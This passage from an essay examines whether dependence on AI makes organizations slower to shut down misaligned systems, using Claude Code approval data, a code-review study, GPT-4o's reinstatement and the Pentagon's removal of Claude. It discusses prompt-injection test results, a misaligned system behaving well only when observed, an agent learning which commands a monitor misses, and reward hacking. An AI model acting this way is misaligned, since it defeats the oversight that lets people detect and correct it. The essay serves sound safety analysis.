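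Developers have also made hidden-instruction attacks harder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against recent Claude models with an automated check switched on, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check, 5.8 percent of attempts succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the test and was promoting the feature. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test amounts to 72 independent trials, and zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. Still, some of the growing trust in agents may be justified.

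Rehberger's claim that companies skip human oversight because "it worked last time" is closer to Vaughan's meaning. It also implies that people will check agents less as they gain experience with them, which can be measured.

### Users who stop approving each step

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026 its default setting required the user to approve each action, but users could switch to automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

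Anthropic interprets the two increases together as active monitoring, much as a driving instructor might stop announcing every turn to a good student but keep a foot near the brake. Its own staff's use of the tool offers some support for this. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The stakes were also usually low, which makes light supervision reasonable. Only 0.8 percent of the actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface appeared irreversible.

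The same figures are also consistent with drift. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing one, but after switching to automatic approval they have to interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore rise with automatic approval even if people were paying less attention. When Anthropic classified the reasons for interrupting, the most common were that the agent needed missing technical information or corrections (32 percent) and that it was slow or stuck (17 percent). Fear of harm was not among the common reasons.

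The longest turns also grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic suggests that this partly reflects users building trust. If so, their trust followed their own uneventful experience more closely than any improvement in the model. However, the study compared newcomers with people who had run 750 sessions within about five months, or roughly five a day. These users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

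An experiment described in the August announcement gives clearer evidence of habit. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6 percent of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Although fifty harmless requests are a fair reason to expect another, these commands were dangerous on their face, so the testers who approved them had probably stopped reading.

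The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose. But real users approve 97 percent of these requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently can be critical when the decisions are fewer and larger.

The automated check blocked 89 percent of the commands in the experiment, and in August Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team subscribers. Users had slipped into approving everything without deciding to, whereas Anthropic made this change openly and published test results to justify it. As a result, one AI system now determines which of another's actions a person sees.

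### Code review at a company told to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

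Total volume tripled, but the number of people reviewing grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

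The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which is consistent with trust in automated review having been earned. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, engineers should have had to undo more work once people reviewed less of it. The company may have found that automated review was good enough for much of its code.

But human review shrank because reviewers could not keep up, and there is no sign that the company first established that it could do without them. The count of undone changes also depends on people noticing faults. Suppose 2 percent of changes are faulty and engineers notice half of the faults, so they undo 1 percent of changes. If the fault rate doubles to 4 percent and engineers who read less code notice only a quarter, they still undo 1 percent. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code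 that will be hard to maintain, and claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Reviewers at the company were no more lenient toward AI-written code. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as human-written ones to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although those from all five were merged faster. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) cautions that fast handling of agents' code may reflect superficial review rather than confidence in the code.

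Workload therefore explains the less thorough review better than growing trust in AI does. At NASA, by contrast, engineers studied the damaged O-rings and came to believe they were safe. The software company's reviewers may have been as wary as ever, but they had less time to review each change.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Some customers canceled their subscriptions, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). One user wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

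OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that "users depended on in their workflows" (Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o a second time, in February 2026, users protested again (Fortune, 2026).

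OpenAI's reversal is evidence that the cost of switching off a model is hard to estimate. OpenAI had better data on its users than anyone, yet Platformer describes Altman as a bit surprised by their reaction. A company that underestimates this cost may promise to stop at a low probability of danger and then find the promise hard to keep. The reversal does not show that OpenAI would keep a dangerous model running to please customers, because it was replacing a product rather than responding to a safety warning.

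### The Pentagon's seven months without a clean break

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic involved a much deeper dependence on AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department would not accept those limits. In late February 2026, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that he gave the Pentagon six months to stop because the technology was already part of military platforms. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

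Claude had been the first AI model to operate on the military's classified networks, and the software company Palantir had built it into Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of another contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data in Excel. Others deliberately delayed the switch, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to stall in the hope of a settlement. The Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing Claude in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

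In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir calls swapping in another model simple, but the department also had to rebuild what it had attached to Claude and retrain the people who used it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies overreliance on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. A hasty replacement can therefore create a new danger, which should count among the drawbacks of switching a model off.

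By September 10 the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic, including everything on Maven (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better and that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model." The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its original deadline (summarized in Korean in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Days later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

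Both men had reasons to play down the disruption. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth. But the department finished in about seven months, far less than the 12 to 18 months that a new certification was estimated to take.

During those months, the military kept using a product that its leadership had officially labeled a security risk. The most dependent user got the most time to stop using it, although its work was among the most dangerous. The case helps show how long a determined and well-funded organization needs to remove a model from its work. If the problem had been misaligned AI, the military would have been exposed to it for most of that time. But the case is poor evidence of how officials treat a danger they believe in, because the label grew out of a contract dispute and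 some of the department's staff thought the order foolish. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### The forecast for misaligned AI

These cases are relevant to a forecast that people will be slower to stop a misaligned AI system the more they depend on it. The reasoning is that dependence makes stopping more costly, and people who face a high cost interpret warnings more favorably. Because signs of misalignment are often ambiguous enough to allow a favorable interpretation, organizations will demand more and more evidence before they stop.

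Dependence on AI is clearly growing. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But a company can depend heavily on AI without depending on any particular model, and the Pentagon's experience shows that even an entrenched model can be replaced. Returning to an older version may be even quicker, as OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

Sometimes stopping part of a system is enough. If driverless taxis kept misreading freeway construction zones, for example, their operator could restrict them to city streets. A partial shutdown is harder when one AI model handles many connected tasks.

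Replacing a model helps only if the replacement doesn't have the same fault. Developers train their models in similar ways, and OpenAI has described reward hacking as common to every leading language model. An older version may have had the fault before anyone noticed it, or may be unable to do work the company has since built around the newer version.

Substitutes are also scarcer when many customers need them at once. The Pentagon was only one customer, and it was moving gradually. Suppose a developer that handles 40 percent of all AI work has to withdraw its models. The remaining developers would have to expand by two-thirds to take over that work, and they could not build the data centers in a week. Hospitals, banks and software companies would compete for the remaining capacity, so a shutdown would harm each of them more than if it were the only one switching.

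Some of the cost of a shutdown would fall on people who never used the model. A halt at one developer might mostly move business to its rivals, but a halt across the industry could also hurt banks that had lent to AI companies and pension funds that owned their shares. Those banks and funds would have a reason to want the warning to be wrong. Even so, OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach show that a developer can stop expensive work.

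### Whether cost changes how people read warnings

The evidence is weaker on whether the cost of stopping changes what people believe about danger. The near-miss experiments did not vary that cost. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find Anthropic's models harmless covers only one company. The Pentagon's reluctant staff liked Claude and resented losing it, but this does not show that the inconvenience changed their estimate of the risk.

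The data on users point to a simpler problem. Most of the testers who approved dangerous commands had probably not read the warning, and they had not reinterpreted it to save money. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed less because there was more to review. A busy organization can therefore miss even unambiguous signs of danger, even if it weighs the ones it sees without bias. That problem is easier to correct than wishful thinking, because managers can measure what people review and plant test cases, as Anthropic did.

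### A clean record from a system that knows it is being watched

Signs of misalignment can be missing as well as ambiguous. A misaligned system might behave well whenever it detects that people are watching, and its record would then provide almost no evidence of whether it is aligned.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 percent chance its system is misaligned in this way, and it then observes 1,000 runs without a problem. An ordinary fault that appears in one run in 100 would almost certainly have shown up by then. But a misaligned system that always recognizes observation would produce the same clean record as a sound one, so the probability should stay at 5 percent.

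The mistake matters when a warning appears. Suppose the system does something suspicious that is 20 times as likely from a misaligned system as from a sound one. If the probability of misalignment was 5 percent, this warning raises the odds from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of about 51 percent. If the company had wrongly let the clean runs reduce the odds tenfold, to 1:190, the same warning raises them only to 20:190, or just under 10 percent. If its threshold for shutting the system down is 10 percent, the company would keep the system running and believe it had weighed the evidence carefully.

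This reasoning justifies looking for other kinds of evidence but not assuming the worst, since someone could use it to distrust any system, however well it behaved. Researchers could test whether the system behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching, or examine its internal workings. Continuous monitoring also helps, because a system that behaves well only under observation does less harm if observation never stops. Anthropic's automated check is a step toward such monitoring, but it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and a misaligned agent might learn which commands it misses.

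### Whether the threshold has to rise

An organization should switch off an AI system when the probability that it is dangerous reaches a threshold equal to the cost of stopping divided by the harm that stopping would prevent. Growing dependence on the system can raise both the cost and the harm, so it does not necessarily justify demanding more evidence. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to draft letters. Stopping it would cost 10, and misalignment could do harm worth 1,000, so the ministry should stop at a 1 percent probability of danger. Years later, the system also pays benefits and manages the ministry's computers. Stopping it would now cost 100, but misalignment could do harm worth 10,000, so the threshold is still 1 percent.

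The forecast is therefore most plausible where the cost of stopping grows faster than the possible harm, or where an organization notices only the cost. The ministry would notice the cost because its staff would complain about every hour without the system. The possible harm would be hard to see as long as nothing went wrong, and much of it might fall on people outside the ministry. If officials updated the cost of a shutdown every year but kept their original estimate of the harm, they would stop only once the probability of danger reached 10 percent.
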